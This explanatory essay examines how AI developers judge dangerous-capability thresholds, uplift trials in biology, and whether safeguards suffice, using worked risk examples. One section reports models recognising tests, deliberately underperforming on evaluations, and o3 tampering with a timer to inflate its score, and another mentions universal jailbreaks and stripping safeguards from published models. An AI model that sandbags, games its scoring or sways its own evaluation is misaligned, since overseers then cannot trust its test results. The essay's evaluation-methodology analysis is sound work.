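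Developers do not always apply this precautionary rule. Anthropic had taken a similar precaution with Claude Opus 4 in 2025. For Opus 4.6, it admitted "a substantial degree of uncertainty" about ruling out CBRN-4, but concluded that the model had not crossed that threshold and did not need the stronger safeguards. One likely reason is that a precautionary finding would have committed the company to safeguards it had not designed. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic's 2025 policy had not yet defined the safeguards for that level. False alarms become more burdensome with each threshold, and developers become more tempted to demand stronger proof of danger.

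### Opus 4.6 and the entry-level researcher

Anthropic has another threshold, AI R&D-4, for models that could "fully automate" the work of an entry-level remote researcher at the company. Such a model might speed up AI development so much that existing ways of assessing risk could not keep up. Opus 4.6 passed most of the automated tests that Anthropic used to rule out this ability, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 technical staff.

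Anthropic surveyed 16 people on whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given better tools. Eleven said this was unlikely, three said it was likely and two said it was already possible. Anthropic then contacted the other five. It reported that they either had been thinking of an easier or different threshold or had become more pessimistic on reflection. Anthropic concluded that the model had not crossed the AI R&D-4 threshold, but wrote on 10 February 2026 that ruling this threshold out required assessments "more subjective than we would like".

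METR, which reviewed Anthropic's wider risk report at the company's invitation, was more critical. Its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) points out that the lowest available answer was "Unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. Sixteen people who each put the chance at 40% would all have chosen that answer, even though a 40% chance is too high to rule the capability out. METR also learned that one of the five staff members had never directly said that the model fell short.

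METR nevertheless agreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low. It relied on its own evaluations and on months of people using Opus 4.6 with no credible report that it had automated a field of research. That is good evidence, but some of it did not exist when Anthropic had to decide on the release.

METR's independence also had limits. Anthropic could have vetoed publication of the review, although it did not and requested no redactions.

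### What would make the forecast a good one?

A good forecaster is calibrated, which means that events given a 20% chance happen about 20% of the time. A developer could check its calibration by recording the probability that each model has crossed the threshold and later comparing these probabilities with the outcomes. The findings on ChatGPT agent and Opus 4.6 give no probability, so nobody could check their calibration even if it later became clear whether the models had crossed the threshold. METR doubts that the staff in Anthropic's survey were calibrated, because people in METR's own randomised trials had trouble judging how AI affected their work.

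A developer would also want to know how often its tests clear a dangerous model and how often they flag a harmless one. The 98% and 60% in the Alder example were invented. Measuring the real figures would require a set of models already known to be dangerous or harmless, and no such set exists for biological weapons.

A test must also be valid, meaning that it measures the ability that matters. Opus 4.6 scored 48% on a virology test on which experts average 22%. Yet PhD-level biologists who used it to write a protocol for reconstructing a difficult virus still made an average of 6.6 critical errors out of a possible 18, too many for a workable protocol. Anthropic writes that it is not sure how uplift on an evaluation translates into real-world uplift, or how much hands-on laboratory skill matters compared with theory.

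If nobody uses ChatGPT agent to make a weapon, that will not show whether OpenAI was right to rate the model "High". The rating may have been a false alarm, or the safeguards that OpenAI switched on when it made the rating may have worked. Removing the safeguards would not settle the question either, because such attacks are so rare that there might be none even if the rating was right.

Forecasts about ordinary work are easier to check than determinations about rare and catastrophic misuse, which are the hardest. If a model could replace junior researchers, companies would start using it that way and people would notice, which is why METR could draw on months of public use.

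### Weak elicitation

A low score shows that a model lacks an ability only if the testers elicited its best performance. OpenAI describes its evaluations as a lower bound on a model's abilities because better prompts, more training or different software could reveal more.

A model's test results can depend heavily on its scaffold, the software that gives it tools and instructions. In one of Anthropic's tests, which asks a model to make a piece of code run faster, Opus 4.6 achieved a 190-fold speedup with the company's standard scaffold and a 427-fold speedup with an experimental one. Anthropic estimates that a human expert would need about 8 hours to reach a 200-fold speedup and about 40 hours to reach a 300-fold speedup. Changing the scaffold therefore raised the result from less than 8 hours of expert work to more than 40, without any change to the model. A similar change could use up a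 safety buffer.

ChatGPT agent apparently changed while SecureBio was testing it. It stopped running long chains of searches and began answering after about 15 seconds of reasoning, and it then did worse than o3 on two sets of questions. A tester who had not watched it work might have attributed the lower scores to weaker biology knowledge.

Scores can also be too high. A model with web access may find the answers online, a problem called contamination. OpenAI lowered an earlier o3 result on laboratory protocols after doing more to remove contamination.

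### Saturated tests

A test is saturated when models do so well on it that their results no longer distinguish them. Suppose models without the dangerous ability improve until they pass Alder's easy test 97% of the time, while models with the ability pass 99% of the time. If the developer initially estimates a 20% chance that its model has the ability, a pass leaves that estimate at about 20%.

By February 2026, much of Anthropic's test suite had become too easy for its models. Opus 4.6 solved nearly every problem in a well-known set of hacking challenges, and Anthropic said it could no longer use its current cyber benchmarks to track progress. The model also passed the lower bar on all six tasks in a computational biology set, which no earlier Claude model had done. Anthropic is retiring one of its AI research test suites.

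Anthropic is right that passing a rule-out test does not prove a model is dangerous. But each test was included because failing it would have been reassuring, and the company chose most of the passing scores itself. When a model passes nearly all the tests, either it is closer to the threshold or the passing scores were too low. In both cases the developer has less reason than before to be confident that the model is below the threshold, and the remaining evidence is opinion, such as the staff survey.

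Developers can also compare a new model with an older one. Anthropic's *System Card* (May 2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 reported that the model did not advance the capability frontier beyond the company's most capable model. A relative claim like this is much easier to establish than an absolute level of ability, but it carries forward any mistake made in assessing the older model.

### Models that recognise tests or underperform on them

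Testers usually assume that a model performs as well as it can. A model that can tell a test from ordinary use could behave differently in the test, and Bengio and colleagues report that models now distinguish the two more often. A model might underperform because low scores serve some goal it has acquired. Training it not to refuse would not necessarily prevent this, because it could still give poor answers without refusing.

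A rule-out test provides much weaker evidence if the model sometimes holds back. Suppose that, for this reason, a model with the dangerous ability would pass Alder's easy test only 70% of the time. A failure would then lower the developer's estimate of the chance that the model has the ability from 20% to 16%, instead of to 1%.

There is some evidence that models can deliberately underperform on evaluations. OpenAI's system card for o3 and the smaller o4-mini (April 2025) reports tests by Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI systems. Both models sometimes underperformed on purpose when this furthered a goal that the testers had given them and strongly urged them to pursue. Because of that prompting, the result is stronger evidence that the models were able to do this than that they were inclined to.

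METR tested the same models and found that o3 sometimes cheated to raise its score. In 5 of 24 attempts at speeding up a piece of code, o3 tampered with the scoring, for instance by altering the timer to record an implausibly short time. METR saw no sign of deliberate underperformance in o3's outputs, but warned that outputs might not reveal it and that reliable detection would probably require analysing a model's internal reasoning.

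Models now also help to run the tests. Anthropic used Opus 4.6 to find faults in its evaluation software and to analyse results under time pressure. The company acknowledges that a model with hidden aims could influence the system that measures it. It found no evidence of such aims in Opus 4.6 and so does not think this happened, but that finding relies partly on tests of the same kind.

### What happens to a score when something depends on it

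Crossing a capability threshold obliges the developer to take expensive measures, and the people who write, run and interpret the tests usually work for that developer.

The way Anthropic surveyed its staff could have influenced the result without anyone cheating. The survey's title included the safety level at stake, and its opening line described the survey as one of the main inputs for ruling that level in or out. The key question appeared under a heading about capabilities "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months". METR thinks this wording may have nudged people towards lower estimates. It also notes that Anthropic followed up only with staff whose answers implied higher risk, though METR had no reason to think the company had pressed them hard.

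Changing the cutoff for a test result can have a similar effect. In the trial where biologists wrote a virus protocol, Anthropic had said that an average below 4.5 critical errors would be an important sign of rising capability. After further analysis and talks with experts, it lowered the figure to 1.8. The change did not affect the finding on Opus 4.6, whose users averaged 6.6 errors. The new cutoff may well be better, since a protocol with four serious mistakes is unlikely to work. But users of the earlier Opus 4.5 had averaged 5.6, not far from the old cutoff, and outsiders cannot easily tell whether Anthropic lowered it to correct a mistake or because a lower figure was convenient.

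A developer could also train a model to score higher or lower on the test itself. Companies want high scores on coding benchmarks, which they advertise, but may want low scores on dangerous-capability tests, where high scores cost them money. Sometimes the same benchmark is used for both purposes. Anthropic reports that Opus 4.6 solved 81% of SWE-bench Verified, a widely quoted set of software problems. It also uses 45 of the harder problems as a safety test with a threshold of 22.5 solved, and Opus 4.6 averaged 21.24. This result had little effect because Anthropic had already adopted the measures that the threshold would trigger. Otherwise, a small change in training or prompting could have determined whether those measures were required.

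A model trained to do badly on a test used in release decisions could score low and still have an ability that users might later recover. Leaving dangerous knowledge out of the training data would also lower the score, but that score would be accurate. Testers can try to tell the two cases apart by retraining the model on a little of the relevant material and seeing how fast the ability appears.

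Developers can weaken these incentives by committing to safeguards or risk reports regardless of the score, which leaves them less to gain from a low one. Anthropic promised a sabotage risk report for every future model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5, whether or not the model crossed AI R&D-4. Its report on Opus 4.6 puts the risk at "very low but not negligible". OpenAI did something similar when it switched on ChatGPT agent's safeguards without waiting for proof that the model had crossed the threshold.

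## Is biological uplift itself a causal effect?

Most biological thresholds depend on whether a model would significantly help a novice, which developers cannot determine from test scores alone. A novice who grows a virus with Alder's advice might have managed it with only a search engine. The developer needs to know the uplift, which is how much more people achieve with the model than with a stated baseline. Nobody can observe the same person attempting the same task for the first time both with and without the model, so uplift is a causal effect, like the effect of a safeguard.

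This is a serious objection to treating threshold determinations as forecasts and sufficiency claims as causal. If a company must estimate a causal effect to say that Alder has crossed its threshold, both judgements look like causal problems. The answer depends on what uplift is and how researchers measure it.

### Difference, ratio and odds

Let p₀ be the share of people who succeed at a task with the baseline alone, and p₁ the share who succeed when they also have the model. Uplift can be a difference, p₁ − p₀, or a ratio, p₁/p₀. Researchers also use the odds ratio, which compares the odds of success, p/(1 − p), in the two groups. Two invented tasks show how far these measures can diverge:

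| Task | Without the model | With the model | Difference | Ratio | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviving a rare virus | 0.1% | 0.4% | 0.3 points | 4 | about 4 |
| Keeping cells alive | 50% | 80% | 30 points | 1.6 | 4 |

If 1,000 people attempt each task, the model adds three successes with the virus and 300 with the cells. The model looks more helpful with the virus when measured by the ratio and with the cells when measured by the difference, while the odds ratio is the same for both. None of these measures includes the severity of the outcome, and three extra viruses could be far worse than 300 extra dishes of healthy cells.

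To estimate expected harm, a developer must multiply the difference between the probabilities of success with and without the model by the number of people who will try and the harm each success would cause. But that difference depends heavily on p₀, the probability without the model, which nobody knows for real attackers. The ratio of the two probabilities, measured on volunteers, may carry over better to people with a different baseline, but that is also an assumption. If a company promises in its framework to act on "significant" help without naming a measure, it can choose one after seeing the results.

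### Which model did the participants get?

A trial can give people the model with or without its safeguards. Suppose 5% of novices complete a task with the internet alone, 20% with a version of Alder without safeguards, and 8% with the safeguarded version that customers will use. The uplift relevant to the capability threshold is 15 percentage points. The safeguards remove 12 of those points, leaving an uplift of 3 points after release.

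A researcher who compared only the internet group with the protected group would find 3 points of uplift but could not tell whether Alder was weak or its classifier was strong. A large uplift would be easier to interpret, because it would show that the model is capable and that the safeguards did not stop these participants.

### Novices in a physical laboratory

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, report the largest trial of novices doing hands-on laboratory work. They recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with at most two weeks' experience of the relevant techniques, and randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and 76 to use the internet alone. The models ran without safety classifiers, so the trial came close to measuring uplift without safeguards.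 The models still had their refusal training, but refusals probably mattered little because the tasks were harmless.

The participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. They attempted five tasks that model reverse genetics, the procedure for making a virus from its genetic sequence. They received safety training but no protocols, and had to pick the right materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones. Staff assessed the samples without knowing which group had submitted them.

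The main outcome was completing three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling DNA (molecular cloning) and producing a harmless virus. Four of the 77 people with access to models completed all three (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). The ratio of these rates is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The result is therefore compatible with any effect from cutting the success rate to about a quarter to more than doubling it.

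The interval is wide because so few people succeeded. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them. They calculate that, at the rates observed, the trial had a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. The lack of a significant difference is therefore weak evidence against a moderate effect.

Other results favoured the models. In the cell culture task, 68.8% of the model group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, and they did so about six days sooner. The difference in success rates was not quite statistically significant. When the researchers split the tasks into 22 steps, the model group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them.

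After seeing how few people had finished, Hong and colleagues pooled all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that access to AI made success at a typical task 1.42 times as likely (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62), with an 85.5% chance that the effect was positive. This analysis deserves less weight than a planned one, but it uses much more of the data. The result makes a fivefold average uplift on such tasks very unlikely for the models of mid-2025. It is weaker evidence about exceptional users, and one such user could be the attacker a developer is worried about.

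The Frontier Model Forum, whose members make the models, helped fund the trial, though funders had no authority over its design. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) describes an earlier trial at Los Alamos National Laboratory. OpenAI supplied the ChatGPT access for that trial, which had only ten participants, too few to narrow the range much.

### Novices at a computer

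The uplift was much larger on computer tasks. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave 57 novices difficult biology problems from eight benchmarks, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Ten people without science backgrounds answered the written questions, alternating between working with and without models. The other 47 could program, and most did one coding task each, either with or without models. The models were from the same generation as those in the laboratory trial, but had their safeguards on.

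Zhang and colleagues write that novices with models were "4.16× more accurate", but that figure is an odds ratio (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). Accuracy rose from about 5% to just over 17%, a ratio of about 3.5 and a difference of about 12 percentage points. On the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of laboratory troubleshooting questions, novices scored 5.1% without models and 27.7% with them, while expert virologists using the internet scored 22.2%.

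The exception was a long virology design task, on which the two groups scored about the same. Everyone had received the key scientific paper for that task, and Zhang and colleagues suspect this removed much of the models' advantage, which would otherwise have come from finding the paper. If so, whether a trial finds any uplift can depend on what the baseline includes.

The study also has a much-repeated finding about safeguards, based on participants' written comments, which the researchers used AI to annotate. Among participants with models, 89.6% gave no indication of difficulty getting dual-use information despite the safeguards. The abstract says they "reported little difficulty", but the suggested topics for the comments did not mention safeguards, so some people may have met an obstacle and not written about it. The annotation was also noisy, recording refusals by a model for 25% of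 participants working with models and 22% of those working without any.

The same paper has better evidence that safeguards sometimes had an effect. When the researchers gave the long virology task directly to four models, two refused most or all of the prompts. The participants were also answering exam questions, many of which a well-designed classifier ought to allow. The study shows that novices gained a great deal from protected models on these questions, but it does not show how the safeguards would have handled someone asking for help with a weapon.

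### Anthropic's acquisition trials

Anthropic has run trials on a task closer to misuse, planning how to acquire a biological weapon. Zhang and colleagues report that novices showed notable uplift in Anthropic's trials of Claude 3.7 Sonnet and the Claude 4 models, and that this contributed to the stricter safety designation for Claude Opus 4. The Opus 4 system card describes a trial in which participants had up to two days to write a plan. Those with only the internet scored 25% on average, and those who also had Opus 4 scored 63%. Anthropic removed the model's safeguards for the trial, so it measured uplift without them.

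These groups were small. Earlier uplift studies typically had 8 to 10 participants, according to Zhang and colleagues. A graded plan is also several steps away from a weapon, and Anthropic found that even the best plan written with Claude 3.7 Sonnet contained mistakes that would have made it fail.

| Trial and outcome | Safeguards | Without the model | With the model | Difference (points) | Ratio |
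|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hong and colleagues, core laboratory sequence | Classifiers off | 6.6% | 5.2% | −1.4 | 0.79 |
| Hong and colleagues, cell culture | Classifiers off | 55.3% | 68.8% | +13.5 | 1.25 |
| Zhang and colleagues, virology troubleshooting | On | 5.1% | 27.7% | +22.6 | 5.4 |
| Zhang and colleagues, questions on human pathogens | On | 10.4% | 41.3% | +30.9 | 4.0 |
| Anthropic, acquisition plan with Opus 4 | Off | 25% | 63% | +38 | 2.5 |

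Of the three planning and question-answering results, virology troubleshooting has the largest ratio but the smallest difference, and the acquisition plan has the smallest ratio but the largest difference. Someone who wanted to make any one of them look the most or least alarming could usually find a measure that did so.

### Why the threshold question is still a forecast

Suppose a pharmacist is deciding whether a medicine needs a childproof cap. She needs to know what would happen to a child who swallowed the pills, which is a causal effect. The cap doesn't change how poisonous the pills are, so for this decision she can estimate their toxicity by any accurate method. Whether the cap keeps children out of the bottle is a separate causal question.

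Unprotected uplift, the effect of giving people the model without safeguards, plays the same part in a release decision as the toxicity of the pills. The company is deciding whether to add safeguards, and adding them does not change what novices could achieve without them. Uplift is therefore a causal effect that the developer can treat as a given, as someone deciding whether to carry an umbrella treats the weather. The sufficiency claim depends on a different effect, that of the safeguards on harm.

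This answers the objection, but an accurate forecast of a causal effect still depends, at least indirectly, on causal evidence. A company may use a benchmark to predict uplift without running a trial for every model, but it has reason to trust the benchmark only if someone has compared benchmark scores with trial results. Threshold determinations therefore require some causal inference, but not about the safeguards, provided that testers measure uplift with the safeguards off.

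Uplift studies also involve an easier kind of causal question. Researchers can randomly assign volunteers to use a model or not, give them harmless materials, and repeat the experiment. They cannot do this with people who want to build a weapon and are trying to defeat a classifier.

### How well do benchmarks predict uplift?

Developers need a substitute for trials because trials are slow. A researcher who worked on the laboratory trial, writing for METR (2026), says that companies typically have days or a few weeks between finishing a model and planning its release. The trial took eight weeks in the laboratory and more than a year of work by a team of four, and it cost $1.9 million. Four new frontier models came out while it was running. He proposes running such trials about twice a year to check the benchmarks that companies use in between.

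A benchmark could predict uplift without resembling laboratory work if models with higher scores reliably produced more uplift. Showing that requires trial results for several models with different scores, but the laboratory trial provides only one result, for a mixture of mid-2025 models that participants chose among freely.

That one result was lower than most people expected. According to METR, OpenAI's o3, one of the models available in the trial, had outperformed 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities. Subject experts and experienced forecasters had predicted that 12% of the internet group and 27% of the model group would complete the core sequence. They overestimated both groups and the gap between them. The trial shows that the benchmarks encouraged overconfidence, but it could easily have missed a moderate effect, so it doesn't show how much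 a developer should discount them.

An uplift trial tests a person using a model, and some of the ability that the model shows alone on a benchmark never reaches that person. The latest models score between 55% and 61% on the Virology Capabilities Test when they take it alone, according to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*, while the novices in Zhang and colleagues' study, who had older models, scored 28%. The same study found a similar gap with models of the same generation. On a molecular biology test, the best model scored 49% alone and novices with models scored 25%.

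### Why success at a computer did not carry over to the bench

Hong and colleagues suggest that part of the problem is that novices cannot judge the answers they get. Experts write benchmark questions in technical language and can often recognise a bad answer. Novices may not know which follow-up question to ask. Joe Torres, a senior author of the trial, told Hindustan Times that the models often produced answers that "looked plausible but were wrong".

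Participants may also have used the models badly. Forty per cent of the model group never uploaded an image, although a photograph of a failing culture might have helped a model diagnose the problem. But people who used the models more did not do significantly better at cell culture, so more use alone would probably not have closed the gap.

The most common explanation is that novices lack tacit knowledge, the know-how that comes from practice. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single model, which makes sense if people learn sterile technique better by watching someone do it than by reading about it.

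Later analysis of the participants' notebooks weakens that explanation. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) examined the cloning task, in which participants had to choose the right DNA fragments from a bank of 17 before assembling them. The original trial recorded 56 people in the model group as having requested the correct materials. Only 12 of them succeeded, so the other 44 appeared to have failed at the hands-on work.

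But many of the 56 had requested several fragments, only some of which were correct. Rodriguez and colleagues checked which ones people used in their last attempt. Of the 60 people who had requested any materials, 27 used the wrong fragments (including the four the trial had already recorded as wrong) and another four used the right fragments with the wrong method. That left 29 with a plan that could have worked, so the success rate at the hands-on step could be as high as 41% (12 of 29) instead of 21% (12 of 56). Choosing fragments is a purely computational step that a good model should excel at, but the models often gave wrong advice.

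The 41% is an upper estimate, because people who chose the right fragments may also have been better in the laboratory. The reanalysis covers only people who had models, so it explains some of their failures but doesn't provide a new estimate of uplift. It still changes the forecast, because better models could help a lot if bad advice caused many of the failures, but would help little if poor laboratory technique caused most of them. Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes and cope better with poorly written questions. They expect that a new trial could find more uplift, although nobody has yet shown this with people in a laboratory.

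Researchers also disagree about how long a lack of hands-on skill would hold back a determined person. In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) argue that “tacit knowledge” covers very different skills. They estimate that a beginner can learn to pipette in weeks without supervision and to follow a protocol in weeks to months, but needs years to learn to diagnose new kinds of failure. The laboratory trial partly supports their argument. More than half of the internet group learned to keep cells alive, which experts had expected to be hard, but cloning and virus production proved harder than expected. The volunteers had eight weeks, and an attacker who could practise for a year would not face the same limits.

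In November 2026, OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduced a benchmark of 100 routine laboratory tasks. OpenAI chose raw data for the tasks because charts selected for scientific papers may hide the ambiguity of everyday work. This should make the test more realistic, but it still tests a model working without a novice, so its value for forecasting uplift depends on whether its scores match the results of future trials.

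### Trained teams

Even a perfect trial of novices would leave out people who already know how to work in a laboratory. These people may gain less from a model because they already know more, or gain more because they can spot its mistakes. The gain also depends on how often people would succeed without the model. If a model doubled everyone's odds of success, novices who would succeed 1% of the time would succeed 2% of the time, while trained people would go from 30% to 46%. The total number of added successes could still be larger among novices, because there are far more of them, but a developer can't determine this by testing only novices.

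METR notes that trials with expert teams are harder to run, since experts are difficult to recruit and success at novel research is hard to define. Some evidence suggests that the people attempting misuse are trained. In September 2026 Anthropic disclosed that it had disrupted five cases in which people used its models in ways that could have supported biological weapons development. Two involved research on making dangerous viruses more potent. *How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) reports that Anthropic took the cases as evidence of state-linked research that evades its access controls, not of an imminent threat. The article also cites a survey of more than 100 national security experts, who thought the chief danger was AI lowering the barrier for less skilled actors and states. The five cases include only what one company detected, so they cannot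 settle who poses the greater risk.

The trial also left out much of what a real attacker would have to do. Participants had a fully equipped laboratory and did not have to acquire materials. A researcher at RAND, a policy research organisation, points out that an attacker would also have to turn the agent into a weapon and release it, and that testing the risk from end to end is very hard. Uplift on laboratory tasks could therefore overstate uplift on a whole attack if these other steps are the main obstacles, or understate it if a model also helps with them.

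### A baseline that moves

Sceptics of biological risk from AI used to argue that a model only repeats what a search engine can find, which would mean that uplift is close to zero. Jasper Götting, a researcher at SecureBio, replied in Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* that getting all the information in one answer is very different from searching for the pieces and probably failing. Zhang and colleagues' results support him for computer tasks, but the laboratory results do not settle the question.

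Comparing a model with the internet alone is becoming artificial. To create an internet-only group, Hong and colleagues had to block chatbots and the AI summaries that now appear in search results. A company that wants to know how much Alder adds to what people can already use would have to let the comparison group use those tools. Each release would then raise the baseline for the next, and the "risk creep" that worries the Frontier Model Forum could build up this way.

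One solution is to compare models directly. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which people used either Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6 to make a piece of software run faster. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the result that took eight hours with Opus 4.6, a speed-up of 1.8 times. Biologists could use the same design. If one trial found that an old model multiplied success by 1.4 compared with using the internet, and another found that a new model multiplied it by 1.5 compared with the old one, the new model's uplift over the internet would be about 2.1 times. That calculation assumes similar people and tasks in both trials, and each added comparison increases the uncertainty.

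### Models newer than the ones tested

Both laboratory trials used models from 2025 or earlier. According to Hindustan Times, Anthropic said in August 2026 that Fable 5 could outperform experts on some highly complex biological tasks. The upper limit of 2.62 in the laboratory trial therefore does not apply to Fable 5. A developer that cites the trial to show that a 2026 model is below its threshold assumes that a year of progress made no difference.

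METR's proposal to rely on benchmarks between trials also depends on the company being able to correct a mistake. If a new trial shows more uplift than expected, the company can strengthen the safeguards on a model it hosts, but not on one whose weights it has published. RAND's researchers found that removing the safeguards from published models was trivial and cheap, so people who had downloaded them would have the full uplift, however large.

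## What has to be true for safeguards to be sufficient?

Suppose Alder's developer has concluded that the model crosses its biological threshold and has designed a safeguard package for it. To release Alder, the company must claim that the package is sufficient. This claim is partly empirical, because the company has to estimate how much harm the package will prevent and how much will remain. It is also partly a value judgement about how much remaining harm is acceptable, so two people who agree on every test result can still disagree about the release.

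Older industries have put numbers on that judgement. According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), US aviation guidance says failures that prevent a safe flight and landing should happen no more than once in a billion flight hours. The UK nuclear industry treats a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 per plant each year as unacceptable and a risk below 1 in a million as broadly acceptable. Some safety rules also require companies to make risks "as low as reasonably practicable", so a company already within its limit would still have to add a cheap safeguard. For frontier AI, METR (2025) noted that there was no consensus on what level of risk is acceptable.

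### Three levels of risk

Suppose, with invented figures, that the yearly risk of a biological attack depends on what the company does with Alder:

| Decision | Yearly risk of an attack |
|---|---|
| Do not release Alder | 1.0% |
| Release it without safeguards | 3.0% |
| Release it with safeguards | 1.2% |

An unprotected release would add 2.0 percentage points of risk and a protected one would add 0.2, so the safeguards remove 90% of the added risk. But the protected release still raises the risk by a fifth, from 1.0% to 1.2%. Both figures are accurate, so the company and a critic could truthfully describe the same release in different ways.

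The company should compare 3.0% with 1.2% if it is going to release Alder anyway and is deciding whether to pay for safeguards, and 1.2% with 1.0% if it is deciding whether to release Alder at all. Red-teaming helps with the choice about safeguards, but no test of Alder can show how likely an attack would be if the company never released it.

The company has to estimate that figure from other evidence. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) starts from a world where attackers do not use language models. It estimates each step of an attack from historical frequencies, past cases and expert feedback, then estimates how much the models add. A companion paper, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), applies this approach to crimes common enough to leave records, such as ransomware attacks on small businesses. But biological attacks by novices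 are so rare that a real estimate of the 1.0% would rest mostly on judgement.

### Marginal risk when a rival has no safeguards

Now suppose a rival publishes a model about as capable as Alder, with no safeguards. Attackers can use it whatever Alder's developer does, so the yearly risk without Alder rises to 2.8%. Releasing Alder without safeguards would raise the risk to 3.0%. If the safeguard package still removes 90% of the risk Alder would add, releasing Alder with the package would raise the yearly risk to 2.82%.

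When the baseline includes the rival's model, Alder's marginal risk is 0.02 points with safeguards and 0.2 points without them. Before the rival's release, Alder's marginal risk with safeguards was 0.2 points. A company that had set a limit of 0.2 points on marginal risk could therefore now drop its safeguards entirely and stay within that limit, while the total risk reached 3.0%.

Three plausible rules give different answers:

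| Rule | Protected Alder, no rival (1.2%) | Protected Alder, with rival (2.82%) | Unprotected Alder, with rival (3.0%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total risk must be at most 1.5% | Release | Do not release | Do not release |
| Alder may add at most 0.2 points to the current risk | Release | Release | Release |
| Alder may add at most 0.2 points if judged as the only such model | Release | Release | Do not release |

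The limit on total risk would stop the company from releasing a protected Alder, even though withholding it would leave the risk at 2.8%. No single developer can meet such a limit once a rival has broken it. Judging Alder as if it were the only such model keeps the safeguards in place but overstates their effect. Before the rival's release, the safeguards lowered the yearly risk by 1.8 percentage points, but now they lower it by only 0.18.

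There is a reasonable argument for considering rivals' models when deciding whether a safeguard is needed. If those models mean the safeguard no longer makes the world appreciably safer, the company could spend the money on something that does. Several companies' frameworks allow them to lower safeguards on roughly this ground. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, object that this lets the least responsible company set the standard for everyone. They find it hard to imagine an airline persuading a regulator to relax its safety measures because a competitor had killed more people.

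Their asbestos analogy is more useful. A worker works in five mines, and exposure at any two is enough to cause a fatal cancer. Each mine owner can argue that the worker would have fallen ill anyway, so each owner's marginal contribution is zero, yet the owners together caused the illness. Some courts hold every owner liable. Similarly, two unprotected models can each have a low marginal risk because the other exists.

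Risk creep also speeds up as more companies release models. *Marginal risk is BS*, a forum post, notes that if ten companies each raise the risk by 1% in a month, the total rises by about 10%. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) therefore recommends that companies or regulators set a stable limit on tolerable risk before anyone assesses marginal risk against it. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* found that developers' policies are inconsistent about whether to compare a new model with a world without modern AI or with the riskiest models already available.

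As with uplift, an increase in risk can look larger or smaller depending on whether it is stated as a difference or a ratio. Adding 0.2 percentage points is a 20% increase when the baseline is 1.0% but only a 7% increase when it is 2.8%, so the ratio makes the same added risk look smaller when the baseline is higher. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) recommends stating the increase in absolute terms, since a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks.

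### From a blocked question to a prevented attack

A safeguard that blocks most dangerous questions does not necessarily prevent most of the harm. Expected yearly harm depends on how many people attempt an attack, how many of them get help past the safeguards, how much that help improves their chances, and how much damage a successful attack does:

Expected harm = N × [g × s₁ + (1 − g) × s₀] × D

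N is the number of attempts a year, g is the share of attackers who get help despite the safeguards, s₁ and s₀ are the chances of success with and without that help, and D is the damage from one successful attack.

Suppose that 100 people a year attempt an attack, each with a 0.01% chance of success alone and a 0.03% chance with Alder's full help. If none of them gets help, the yearly risk of an attack is about 1.0%. If all of them do, it is 3.0%. If 10% do, it is 1.2%, as in the table above. A red team can help the company estimate g, but the risk also depends on the other quantities:

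| What changes after a protected release | Yearly risk |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.2% |
| The release attracts 50 more attempts | 1.8% |
| A jailbreak spreads, and half of attackers get help | 2.0% |
| Blocked attackers all switch to the rival's model | 2.82% |

**Attempts and deterrence.** A famous and capable model might attract people who would not otherwise have attempted an attack, while monitoring might deter some people. If 20 of the 100 attackers avoid Alder because they fear being reported to the police, but carry on without it, the risk falls only from 1.2% to 1.16%. If those 20 give up altogether, it falls to 0.96%, which is lower than if the company had never released Alder. A company that counts deterrence as a benefit therefore needs to know whether the people it deters give up or carry on without the model.

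**Adaptation and decay.** An estimate of g covers the attacks the red team tried, but attackers keep looking for new ones after the test. The most serious discovery would be a universal jailbreak, a method that gets past the safeguards on almost any question, because one skilled person can find it and many unskilled people can copy it. Suppose the share of attackers who get help rises evenly from 10% to 50% over a year. The risk for that year is 1.6%, and by the end of it attacks are succeeding at a rate of 2.0% a year. Patches may also lower g, but either way the launch-day estimate soon goes out of date.

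**Displacement.** Attackers may turn to another model when Alder refuses to answer. Each has a 0.028% chance of success with the rival's model, so Alder's safeguards achieve little if everyone switches. Williams and colleagues doubt that everyone would, because attackers may not know which model is the most dangerous and a published model can be harder to use than an app. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) note in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that running and retraining the largest published models takes substantial computing power and expertise. But they add that once someone has stripped out a model's safeguards, that person can pass the altered version to many others.

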